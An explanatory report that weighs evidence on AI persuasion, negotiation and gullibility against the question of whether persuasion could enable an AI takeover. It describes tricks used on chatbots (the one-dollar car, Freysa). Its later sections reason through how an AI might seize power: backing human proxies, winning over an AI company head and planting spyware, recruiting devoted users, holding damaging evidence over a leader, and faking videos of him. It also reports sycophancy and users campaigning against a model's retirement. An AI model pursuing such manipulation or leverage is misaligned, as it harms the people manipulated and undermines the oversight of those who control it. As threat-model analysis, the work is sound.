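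Outside games, gullibility has been the most visible social failure of AI agents. In December 2023 a man told a California Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree with anything a customer said, then got it to agree to sell him a new car for one dollar, though he never received the car. In November 2024 programmers put an agent called Freysa in charge of a pot of cryptocurrency, ordered it never to give the money away, and charged people for each attempt to persuade it to. After 481 failed messages, somebody won about $47,000 by convincing it that its command for paying out money was for receiving it.

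A human clerk wouldn't fall for either trick. Language models are vulnerable because their owner's orders and a stranger's messages both reach them as text, and they can mistake one for the other. This weakness has little to do with understanding feelings, so a high score on an emotional-intelligence test doesn't protect against it.

A few of the models that Zhu and colleagues tested sometimes accepted terms worse than walking away, even without being tricked. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 did so most often, about 5% of the time. The researchers had already screened out models that couldn't walk away when no good deal was possible, so an average model would probably do worse. They suggest that models that accept bad terms may be too inclined to close a deal.

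### Skills that come apart

In the negotiation games, skill at bargaining and skill at arithmetic did not always go together. xAI's Grok 3 reversed the bookish stereotype, bargaining about as well as the middle of the field but getting its sums right only 15% of the time. GPT-5.2 got every sum right and also had one of the best reputations.

Different social skills are only loosely linked, even in humans. Among the people Schlegel and colleagues tested, scores on one emotional-intelligence test correlated at only about 0.32 with scores on another, where 1 would be a perfect match. Short tests are noisy, which lowers that figure, but most people can think of a gifted salesman who judges character badly. Scores also rose slightly with vocabulary, contrary to the stereotype of the awkward professor.

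"Good with people" is therefore too broad a description to determine which routes to power an AI could use. An AI that pays strangers to run errands mostly needs to spot when they lie. One that poses as an employee in a helpdesk chat has to sound ordinary for ten minutes, which GPT-4.5 could probably do in early 2025. None of these tests measured the ability to win devoted followers, because they all involve short encounters or written questions.

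Some gaps are easy to close. Telling GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person doubled its score in the Turing test. In the job negotiation, a planning aid that tracked what the other side wanted raised Claude Opus 4.5 from 80% to 90% of the best possible total, without any change to the model. Gullibility has been harder to fix, and Anthropic's shopkeeper was still easy to fool after its upgrade.

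## How persuasive are current AI systems, and is charm the reason?

An AI that is easy to fool can still be good at changing people's minds, and researchers have run much larger experiments on persuasion than on bargaining or spotting lies. Volunteers rate their agreement with a statement, such as one about a proposed government policy, from 0 to 100 before and after an AI tries to persuade them. Other volunteers chat about something unrelated, because answers shift a little even without persuasion. If agreement rises by 12 points after the persuasive chat and by 2 after the unrelated one, the AI's effect is 10 percentage points.

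### Against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding comparison with people so far. It tested leading AI models against skilled human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. The researchers registered their plans beforehand, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. The volunteers weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

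The human persuaders included ordinary people recruited online, winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, world championship debaters, and canvassers from a British fundraising firm who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The experts could research the issues in advance and had a financial incentive to try hard. The debaters, who also practised for hours, competed for bonuses of £1,000, and the canvassers earned £140 an hour.

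The AI still moved opinions 8.2 points further than laypeople did, 5.9 further than the canvassers and 4.6 further than the elite debaters. Its average effect in the first two experiments was about 13.9 points, roughly one and a half times the debaters' effect and more than twice the laypeople's. This is a clear lead, but it is far from an ability to persuade anyone of anything.

No individual human did better than the AI. The humans were also surprisingly similar in persuasiveness, typically differing by less than a point within the same group. If a gift for winning people over worked in text chat, a few people should have stood out, but nobody did. However, Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test successful politicians, salespeople or negotiators, who they acknowledge might do better. The persuaders were also typing, so they couldn't use their voice, face or a handshake as a canvasser can.

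### Slowing the AI down

The AI wrote an average of 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Over a typical conversation of six turns, the AI would write about 1,760 words and a debater about 320.

To find out whether this explained the gap, Hackenburg and colleagues first gave the human debaters a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the AI would have said at key moments. The AI's lead shrank but didn't disappear.

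They then slowed the AI to the debaters' pace. Delaying its replies was easy, but the models followed length instructions only loosely, so the researchers reset the target length every day. The new target was (E − p × M) / (1 − p), where E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of its conversations already finished. For example, if E is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of its conversations, its new target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words, which would bring its final average back to 51.

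| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before replying | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| AI held to human pace | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | n/a |

The table compares each group with the AI in its own experiment, so the debaters' gap is 6.0 points here but 4.6 points when the experiments are pooled. When the AI was limited to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points.

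An automated system then counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37, and the slowed AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted how far opinions moved with an R² of 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. The relationship is logarithmic, so going from 10 claims to 20 helps about as much as going from 20 to 40. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in how persuasive humans and AI were.

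The slowdown is stronger evidence than the number of claims because volunteers were randomly assigned to the slowed AI. The number of claims wasn't randomized, so persuaders who make many claims may differ in other ways too. But the slowdown changed both length and speed, so it can't show which mattered more.

The claims didn't need to be true to persuade people. The number of accurate claims predicted the persuasive effect less well (R² = 0.75) than the number of all claims. Volunteers were also bad at noticing falsehoods, since the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relationship to their sense that the other side had lied.

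Where the researchers could look for charm, they found little sign that it helped. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or sympathetic listening than on facts, but they were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts. The AI also used fewer words that signal certainty, such as "definitely", than people did, although Antonakis and colleagues count showing conviction as part of charisma.

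### What makes one model more persuasive than another

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), a larger study by several of the same researchers, also points to facts as the reason AI is persuasive. In it, 76,977 British adults talked to 19 models about 707 political issues. The researchers varied the models, their training, their instructions and the information the models had about each participant.

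| Change | Average gain in points |
|---|---|
| Having a conversation instead of reading a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the AI to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Training a model with ten times the computing power | 1.6 |
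| Giving the AI personal information about the listener | 0.4 |

For the third change, the researchers trained a model on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change someone's mind. At every turn, another model drafted at least 12 replies and the trained model picked the most promising. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, from about 6 points to 9, at least matching a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. A system therefore doesn't need a giant data centre to be that persuasive.

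The researchers also told models to use particular styles. Appealing to the listener's moral values and deep canvassing, a method built on listening and sharing experiences, did worse than a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Both styles are close to the ingredients of charisma on the signalling definition. An AI may perform them badly, so the result doesn't show that they fail when a gifted person uses them.

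In short political chats, using personal information to tailor messages helped much less than many people feared, adding less than one point in each version the researchers tried. But they gave the models only demographic details, political views and the listener's own reasons, which is much less than an assistant might learn over several years.

Models that made more factual claims were often less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. But the false claims didn't explain the persuasion, because another model told to fabricate information made more false claims and was no more convincing.

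Combining the most effective settings would shift opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who began by disagreeing. On average, an opponent who started at 30 would end at about 57, slightly past the middle of the scale. That could matter a great deal in a close referendum, but it wouldn't turn opponents into devoted followers.

### The AI was likeable too

People didn't find the AI cold, which complicates the idea that it won only because of the information it gave. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers raise money for Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had collected for the charity for seven years. After the conversation, each volunteer received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it.

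The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence compared with an unrelated chat, while the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. The difference was 14.7% of the bonus. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more. Participants rated the AI as more empathetic, more enjoyable to talk to and better informed than the canvassers.

Empathy may have helped persuade people to donate, or people who had just been convinced may have rated everything about the conversation more favorably. The ratings seem to fit the second explanation better, because the AI scored higher than the canvassers on all 14 questions about how they had persuaded people, including some about strategies the AI had not been instructed to use. Hackenburg and colleagues also raise this possibility. They didn't test a slowed-down AI in the donation experiment, so the evidence that volume explains the AI's lead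 applies only to opinions, not to donations.

The earlier slowdown is a partial test of whether warmth explains the AI's persuasiveness. When the AI wrote shorter, slower messages, ratings of its arguments and of how much people learned fell by about 11.8 points. Ratings of feeling understood and enjoying the conversation also fell, by 6.8 and 6.4 points. The slowed AI seemed more human to people but persuaded them less. Because warmth and information partly moved together, the experiment can't rule out that warmth contributed to the persuasion.

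An AI might also gain influence through a group. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) tested this with volunteers from a Japanese crowdsourcing site by adding a second AI agent to the conversation, which argued with the persuader. Volunteers changed their attitudes more when they saw the second agent persuaded, and the effect was larger if they had first done an icebreaker with it. Getting acquainted with the second agent seems to have made its example more powerful, though the persuader itself didn't need to be the likeable one.

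### Voices, faces and a whale

Charisma is hard to observe in text chat, so experiments with speech are more revealing. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) studied 616 people in Britain, most of whom spoke aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes on whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. For two groups, they instructed the model to keep to one side of the debate but not to persuade anyone. Opinions moved towards the model's side in both groups, and more strongly when it argued that feminism hadn't gone far enough. Opinions also moved towards "not far enough" when the model had no assigned side, probably because it already leaned that way.

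Frantzi and colleagues also measured sycophancy, meaning that the model flattered people or softened its disagreement until it hardly challenged them. Sycophancy affected how people experienced the conversation but wasn't associated with how far their opinions moved. This is only weak evidence against charm, because the model was sycophantic in nearly every conversation. With so few blunt conversations for comparison, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

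In an audio test in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), a speaking AI also changed people's opinions, but the test had only 24 participants, who could read a transcript as they listened.

Neither voice experiment compared the AI with a human speaker. If AI is more persuasive in text because it writes more words, its lead should shrink in speech, since listeners can take in only so many words a minute and a practised human can talk just as fast. In Frantzi and colleagues' study, the two sides together spoke about 1,300 words per conversation, fewer than the AI alone would write in a typical text debate. An AI could still put more facts in each sentence. Nobody seems to have tested whether an AI would beat a champion debater in speech.

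The best evidence that presence matters for persuasion comes from *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026), an experiment that randomly assigned 576 Americans to six groups. Four groups each talked aloud to a different animated figure: a beluga whale, the activist Greta Thunberg, the actress Emma Watson or an unnamed woman. The fifth group typed to a chatbot, and the sixth had no conversation. Participants then chose between products with more or less packaging in four categories, including shampoo and snacks.

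Compared with having no conversation, talking to any of the four figures led people to choose about 0.4 to 0.6 more low-packaging products out of four. The text chatbot made no difference. The chatbot and the four figures all had the same sheet of facts, so information can't explain why the unnamed woman did better than the chatbot. Her face, her voice or the act of speaking must have helped, but the experiment varied all three together.

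Fame added no detectable influence. The four figures' results were too close to tell apart, and ratings of how attractive, trustworthy and expert they seemed didn't track their influence. The Thunberg figure had the largest effect on shopping choices, yet people rated it about as credible as the chatbot that had no effect. Participants didn't actually buy anything, and none of the conversations changed donations, support for climate policy or willingness to share climate information. Two months later, only the whale group was still clearly choosing differently from the group that had no conversation. By then, half the participants had dropped out and some had talked to their figure again.

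### Ten months later

Persuasion would be of little use in a takeover if its effects faded within a few months. In September 2026, five to ten months after the original conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked their volunteers the same questions again, and 2,782 of those from the three opinion experiments replied.

| Measure | Straight after | At follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on opinions | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
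| Human persuaders' effect on opinions | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, not distinguishable from zero |
| AI's lead over canvassers in donations | 14.7 points | 1.4 points, not distinguishable from zero |

About a seventh of the AI's effect on opinions lasted. Volunteers also received a new £1 about four and a half months after the conversation, and by then neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations. The researchers hadn't registered this follow-up in advance, but they had little reason to seek out a result that doesn't favor the AI.

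In the earlier *Science* study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If about 40% of the remaining effect survived each month after that, almost nothing would be left after ten months. A small part of the change therefore seems to last, although the two studies used different models and issues.

An AI that talks to someone every day wouldn't have to rely on one conversation. Suppose each monthly talk adds 10 points and 40% of the accumulated change survives to the next. The change would eventually reach about 16.7 points after each talk and fall to about 6.7 before the next. This assumes that the tenth talk works as well as the first, which seems unlikely once someone has heard the arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues call for tests of repeated conversations because they can't determine this from their own study.

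### People who agreed to listen

All the participants had volunteered, and most were paid. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on opinions, a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Outside a study, many people would stop after a few messages, so an AI would have to hold their attention to present a large number of facts. The researchers suspect that a message's reach may matter more than its persuasiveness.

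The human persuaders were also strangers. A friend, doctor or commanding officer can draw on years of trust, so the AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to them. An AI that became someone's familiar adviser could likewise draw on trust that a human stranger lacks. The chat software also slowed the human persuaders, because they couldn't paste in prepared answers or type while waiting for a reply.

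The volunteers in these experiments didn't know whether they were talking to an AI, but knowing might not have made the AI less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as AI-generated didn't make it less persuasive. According to Nature Asia, participants in separate election experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and it still had an effect.

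### From opinions to actions

Those election experiments show that a chatbot can shift people's opinions without changing what they plan to do. Before the 2024 US election, a chat of about six minutes moved support for a candidate by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. In Canada and Poland the shift was about 10 points. The chatbots seldom changed how people planned to vote, Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports. People mostly felt a little warmer towards the candidate they opposed.

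*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by five of the researchers behind the debater study, measured actions directly in two experiments with 14,779 people in Britain. Models tried to get them to sign real petitions on subjects such as facial recognition and child poverty, without revealing this aim. To sign, people had to enter their real name and email address, which went to the petition's website.

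The AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, which are large effects for a short conversation.

But how much an AI changed people's attitudes was unrelated to how well it got them to act. Supplying facts drove the change in attitudes, but the researchers found no evidence that it drove the signatures. They also compared eight strategies for prompting action, including stirring up moral outrage, helping people plan exactly when they would act, and leading them through a series of small commitments. All eight worked about equally well, so no emotional technique stood out.

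The two kinds of influence also work on different people. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the election experiments, reports that the chatbots were better at reducing opposition than at mobilising supporters. In the petition experiments, the effect on signing came mostly from people who already supported the cause. An AI could therefore weaken opposition and get small favours from sympathisers, but neither result shows it turning an opponent into an activist.

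| What the person did | Effect of the AI | What it cost the person |
|---|---|---|
| Moved a slider on a political issue | 13.9 points | Nothing |
| Signed a real petition | 12.8 to 19.7 more people in every 100 | A name and an email address |
| Donated from a £1 bonus | 21.3 pence more | Up to £1 |
| Broke the law, risked injury or obeyed an order against their conscience | No experiment here measured it | Possibly a job, freedom or life |

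The gap between the last two rows is enormous, and extrapolating from the first three doesn't close it. Someone may give away 20 pence of a bonus because it hardly matters to them. If effects on attitudes can't predict who signs a petition, they are even worse at predicting who would sabotage a power station.

Research on obedience suggests that how dangerous an AI is may not depend on how persuasive it is. In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. In one well-known version, about two-thirds continued to the strongest shock. When volunteers hesitated, the experimenter told them that the experiment required them to continue, without using arguments or charm to win them over. They seem to have obeyed because he was the scientist in charge. When he gave his instructions by telephone,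 only about a fifth obeyed to the end.

Critics have found that some volunteers doubted the shocks were real, so the exact shares who obeyed are uncertain. The drop in obedience when orders came by telephone is still relevant to an AI, which is always at a distance. An AI that wanted this kind of obedience would probably gain more from holding a recognised position, or faking one, than from writing another 240 words per message.

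## Could persuasion alone be enough for a takeover?

A single conversation with a chatbot shifts opinions by several points on average, and most of that shift disappears within a year, so a takeover by persuasion alone looks far-fetched. But some people argue that persuasion far weaker than hypnosis could be enough, either because an AI could influence a whole society for years or because it would have to win over only a few well-placed people.

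### Persuasion tools

Two years before the release of ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, described how people could lose control of the future through AI that has no goals of its own and can't do most of what humans do. Kokotajlo, who later became the lead author of *AI 2027*, listed six kinds of tool:

- analyzers, which test messages on different groups, as political campaigns already do
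- feeders, the recommendation algorithms that decide what people read and watch
- chatbots that companies build to keep users engaged and could retrain to persuade them
- coaches, which know a lot about the person you are talking to and tell you what to say next
- drugs that make people more suggestible
- the "Imperius Curse", an input that makes its target agree to a request or switch sides, which he thought might work on other AIs but presumably not on humans

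He pictured society as a contest between ideologies. Each would use persuasion tools on outsiders to win converts, and on its own members to protect them from rival ideas. Larger ideologies have more money and data, so they would get better tools, and a few ideologies would replace many. Such a society would be worse at noticing and solving problems, including the dangers of AI. People could lose the ability to reduce those dangers well before any AI takes control.

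Small advantages can compound. Kokotajlo thought it would be a big deal if a tool made a group's messages spread at a 10% higher rate. If each person who receives a rival's message passes it to one other person, and each person who receives the group's passes it to 1.1 on average, then after 20 rounds the group is reaching 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, times as many new people as the rival. The advantage lasts only until rivals get the same tool.

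Kokotajlo expected progress to be gradual and defences to improve, and he gave only a 5% chance that the problem was more important than AI alignment, the work of getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. His subtitle was "AI takeover without AGI or agency?", wording he later called a mistake. If an ideology conquered the world with persuasion tools, humans would still hold the power. Groups competing for followers would do best with ideas that people already like, so the winner would probably resemble an existing religion or political movement. The result could still be terrible and permanent, but an AI with unusual goals of its own would have to get power some other way.

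### Many proxies, one winner

The forum post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* assumes an AI that wants power. The AI could pick several ambitious people as proxies, help them all rise and put more effort into those who make progress. Only one of them would have to end up running a country. The writer expects an AI to have much faster routes to power, but offers this one as proof of what is possible, because Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon all came to rule countries with only human abilities.

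Governments have backed collections of proxies like this. During the First World War, Germany supported Irish, Indian, Finnish and Russian revolutionaries against its enemies. The rifles it shipped for the 1916 rising in Dublin never arrived, and the Indian plot failed. In April 1917 it also let Lenin cross its territory by train on his way home to Russia. He seized power that November and made peace with Germany the following March. Eight months later Germany lost the war, and Lenin's government cancelled the treaty. Germany's help had not given it lasting influence over him. An AI would be better placed if its proxies still needed its advice after they had won.

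The writer also suggests that an AI might not need a mass following if it won over the head of a leading AI company. The AI could plant spyware in the code written by the company's models, which runs almost everywhere, and almost a billion people talk to the company's chatbot. The writer thinks these leaders would be easier to win over than most people, because the job attracts those who expect AI to turn out well, and because people are biased in favour of things they helped create.

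This is the most plausible part of the post, since the leaders already want to believe that their AI is trustworthy. But persuasion is only the first step, and the AI then relies on hacking and on the company's reach. Persuading one leader may also not be enough, because engineers review code and boards can dismiss chief executives. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, but had to take him back within five days, after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. A leader with loyal staff is evidently hard to remove, but OpenAI's staff might have been less loyal to someone who seemed to be taking orders from a chatbot.

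### Would other people push back?

The writer was responding to a friend's argument that the market for power is mostly efficient. In an efficient financial market, so many people are looking for bargains that none lasts long. Similarly, if a clever talker could easily gain control of a country, somebody would already have done it and rivals would have learned to stop the next one. The friend added that people, unlike computer programs, notice strange events and adapt to new tricks.

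People do adapt to new forms of persuasion. In 1994, about 44% of those who saw one of the first web banner ads reportedly clicked on it, whereas typical rates are now well under 1%. But that learning took years, and a campaign aimed at a few people might be over in months. An efficient market also offers little protection against someone with an ability nobody else has, just as a trader with better information can still make money. The writer replies that revolutions are common, so societies have often failed to stop political geniuses in hard times.

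If rivals also had persuasive AI, the advantage might cancel out. One reader of the post expected that more people would then compete for power, which would spread it more evenly. Two candidates with equally good AI advisers would gain little advantage over each other, but this protects voters from the candidates more than from the adviser. Companies often give money to both parties to have influence with whoever wins, and an AI that advised both candidates would have similar influence. Voters are better protected if the candidates use AIs from different companies and those AIs don't cooperate.

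### Waiting for a crisis

Dictators also depended on circumstances. Lenin might have died in exile if the First World War had not wrecked the Russian state. Hitler, whose speeches seem to have won few extra votes, led a minor party until the Depression. The post argues in response that an AI could also fail for years until an opportunity came. The AI could help cause a crisis, and AI may cause one anyway by putting people out of work. The post adds that dictators are far more likely than other people to have wanted power and planned for it, which luck wouldn't explain.

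That last argument is sound, but it shows less than it seems to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people in a population of 100 million are planning to seize power. Ten people succeed, five of them planners. A planner has a 0.5% chance of success, and anyone else has about a 1 in 20 million chance. Planning multiplies a person's chances by 100,000, yet 99.5% of the planners fail.

An AI could improve its odds by backing many human proxies, but this helps less if they would all fail for the same reason. If it backs 200 proxies who each have an independent 1% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. But if nobody can succeed without a national crisis, which has a 20% chance of happening, and each proxy has an independent 5% chance once it does, the chance that at least one succeeds is only about 20%, even though each proxy's overall chance is still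 1%. Backing more proxies would hardly help, so the AI would have to wait for a crisis or cause one.

Proxies could also expose the AI, as hired workers could, unless it hid its involvement from them. The AI would also have less time than Lenin had, because companies replace their models every few months.

### Followers who still have to do the work

Another reader asked what an AI would do with its followers if it couldn't run a civilisation without them. Such an AI might be little different from a company head who persuades people to live by his values. Someone replied that the AI would convince everyone that alignment was solved, get robots built faster, and take over once the robots could do the work. They added that people would probably also build the robots if alignment really had been solved. A rush to build them would therefore give little warning of a takeover.

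Followers are also more useful than the objection implies. An AI that needs people to keep the power on is in the same position as every human ruler so far, and the post points out that Stalin still got an atomic bomb. Human rulers die, though, and their successors can change course, as Nikita Khrushchev did when he denounced Stalin in 1956, three years after Stalin died. An AI could last much longer. If it kept people loyal for generations, it could control their future even though humans did all the work.

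Persuasion alone probably could not keep people loyal long enough for an AI to stay in power. Soviet schools taught communism for about seventy years, and the police punished many of those who rejected it, yet the Soviet state collapsed within a few years of its leaders relaxing their control. An AI that relied on people to run its power stations would have to keep persuading them, since they could always change their minds, or use persuasion to get something more reliable, such as an army or robots.

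### Are people that easy to fool?

Kokotajlo's list of further reading included *Not Born Yesterday*, a 2020 book by the psychologist Hugo Mercier. Mercier argues that people are much harder to fool than most of us think. They compare a message with what they already believe, consider whether its source is competent and well-meaning, and weigh the reasons it offers. He argues that people become more stubborn, not more gullible, when something disrupts these checks, and that propagandists and demagogues succeed mostly by telling people what they were already inclined to believe.

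Religious recruitment offers some evidence that converts are hard to win. In 1979 about 1,000 people in Britain attended residential workshops run by the Unification Church, often called the Moonies, which critics accused of brainwashing. The sociologist Eileen Barker found that around 90% had nothing more to do with the church and fewer than 4% were still members two years later, even though all of them had been interested enough to attend. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* accepts this difficulty, but suggests that an AI would have an easier task than a human cult leader because it would be "a god that actually responds to prayers". The paper also suggests that an AI could target children, as religions have done.

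In *Import AI 462*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) called the results of the persuasion experiments "definitive". The results fit Mercier's account only partly. People responded to arguments full of facts, as he would expect, but they were bad at noticing which facts were false.

Mercier also distinguishes beliefs that people act on from beliefs they merely hold. According to Pizzagate, a 2016 conspiracy theory, a Washington pizzeria was hiding a child-abuse ring. Polls suggested that millions of Americans believed it, but hardly any of them did more than leave the restaurant bad reviews. If a chatbot changed millions of minds in this shallow way, few of those people would act on its behalf.

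One believer did go to the pizzeria with a rifle. Mercier's argument is about typical people, but an AI looking for proxies needs unusual ones like him, and a chatbot that talks to hundreds of millions of people has a good chance of finding some.

### Devotion nobody asked for

A few people have already become devoted to chatbots. Blake Lemoine, a former Google engineer, risked his career for a chatbot he believed was sentient, but he didn't win anyone else over. He arranged for a lawyer to talk to the chatbot and took his case to the press. Before losing access to his work account, he asked about 200 colleagues to take good care of the chatbot, but nobody replied, according to the Washington Post. Google later dismissed him.

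A much larger group formed around GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and the company restored GPT-4o within days. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from the campaign. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 after about two weeks' notice, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

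Not all of the campaigners were devoted to the model. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts and found that about 27% expressed attachment, such as companionship. About 13% described practical dependence, such as work built around the model. Some posts did both, and about two-thirds did neither.

An AI can gain followers without seeking them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that users called GPT-4o's successors "cold" and "soulless". The paper also cites a researcher's warning that a model that responds well to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment itself a safety concern. There is no public evidence that GPT-4o was trying to recruit defenders, although OpenAI withdrew an update in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering.

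The campaign also got OpenAI, a large company, to reverse a decision. But the users had influence because many were paying customers, and they asked only that OpenAI keep offering the model. Six months later they couldn't stop OpenAI from retiring it, because the company still controlled the computers it ran on.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* goes further and treats delusions involving chatbots, often called "AI psychosis", as clear evidence that existing AI can "hack" people. Three sources give some idea of how common such cases are. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the widest in scope, estimates the percentage of users who show warning signs in a given week. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) converts one of OpenAI's percentages into a number of people, using the company's figure of 800 million weekly users. In *Characterizing Artificial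 Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of patients who received mental health care at a Tennessee medical centre between December 2022 and April 2026.

| What was counted | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, per week | 0.07% | About 560,000 |
| ChatGPT users with possibly heightened emotional attachment to it, per week | 0.15% | About 1.2 million |
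| Mental health patients whose chatbot use worsened a psychosis | 0.013% | 28 of 215,712 |
| Those among the 28 whose delusions focused on the AI | 0.003% of all patients | 6 |

Many people would be ill without chatbots, so the weekly total of 560,000 is less alarming than it looks. Psychotic disorders affect roughly four people in 1,000 each year, which would be about three million of ChatGPT's users. OpenAI also warns that when a condition is very rare, even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If 0.01% of users were in crisis and the test wrongly flagged another 0.06%, it would flag 0.07% in total, and six of every seven people flagged would be healthy.

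The hospital figure has the opposite weakness, because it misses patients whose doctors never asked about chatbots or didn't record the answer. Bergson and colleagues consider it consistent with OpenAI's estimates, but it covers patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's estimates cover users in a single week. In 18 of the 28 cases, the chatbot seemed to amplify symptoms the patient already had. In only three, or about one patient in 72,000, did it seem to trigger psychosis in someone previously healthy.

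Reports from people who say chatbots harmed them, or from their relatives and friends, show what devotion to a chatbot can look like. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 such reports collected by a support group. Clinicians judged that 102 of them described delusions, most commonly a belief that the AI was conscious (47 reports). In about half of the 102, the chatbot had endorsed the person's beliefs. The reports can't show how common the problem is, because people chose to send them in and nobody verified them.

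Across all 185 reports, 57% mentioned social isolation and 17% mentioned losing a job. Someone who has lost their friends and their job may be devoted, but would struggle to recruit others or get an AI into a government office. This is one reason devotion to chatbots has not so far produced coordinated power. Another is that each user usually talks to the chatbot alone, and it tells different people different things, whereas Lenin's followers belonged to one party and read the same newspapers.

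A commenter on the forum post suggested that a likeable AI, even if it wasn't brilliant, could get perhaps five talented people with different skills attached to it and coordinate them on difficult tasks, such as winning over a politician who dislikes computers. But the commenter thought that the most useful recruits, young engineers and security experts, seemed resistant. Most of the attached users the commenter had seen were older, and about four-fifths were women.

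The clinical evidence doesn't match that impression. Nineteen of the 28 hospital patients were male, and their median age was 27.5. Of the reports to the support group that gave a gender, 55 concerned men and 25 women. But these figures are about delusion, so the commenter could still be right about affection.

People can also have intense experiences with chatbots without being ill. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* mentions users who report a kind of "spiritual awakening", which can be profound and destabilising but which doctors don't classify as mental illness. Healthy believers would be more useful to an AI than people in a psychiatric crisis, and nobody has counted them. If one in 10,000 of the 1.2 million people with signs of strong attachment would take a serious risk for a chatbot, that would be 120 people. They would be strangers scattered around the world, but an AI that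 talked to all of them could introduce them.

### Borrowed charisma

An AI that works through a charismatic proxy needs to appeal only to him, because his followers can admire him without knowing that the AI exists. He probably wants to win more than anything else. If the AI writes better speeches than his staff and usually predicts his opponents' next moves correctly, he has good reason to keep it even if he finds it dull.

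Keeping control of the human proxy is harder. His followers are devoted to him, so if he turned against the AI after winning, he could switch it off and keep their support. To deter him, the AI might hold damaging evidence about how he won, or be ready to support a rival from among its other proxies. Neither would require charm, but a leader who loved the AI would have less reason to betray it, so charisma would still be useful, particularly before the AI had any other leverage over him.

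The AI would also inherit the leader's weaknesses. He could die, fall ill or be ruined by a scandal or a string of failures, and his followers might not accept whoever the AI supported next. If he died, the AI could keep releasing faked videos of him, but his family and bodyguards would know he was dead.
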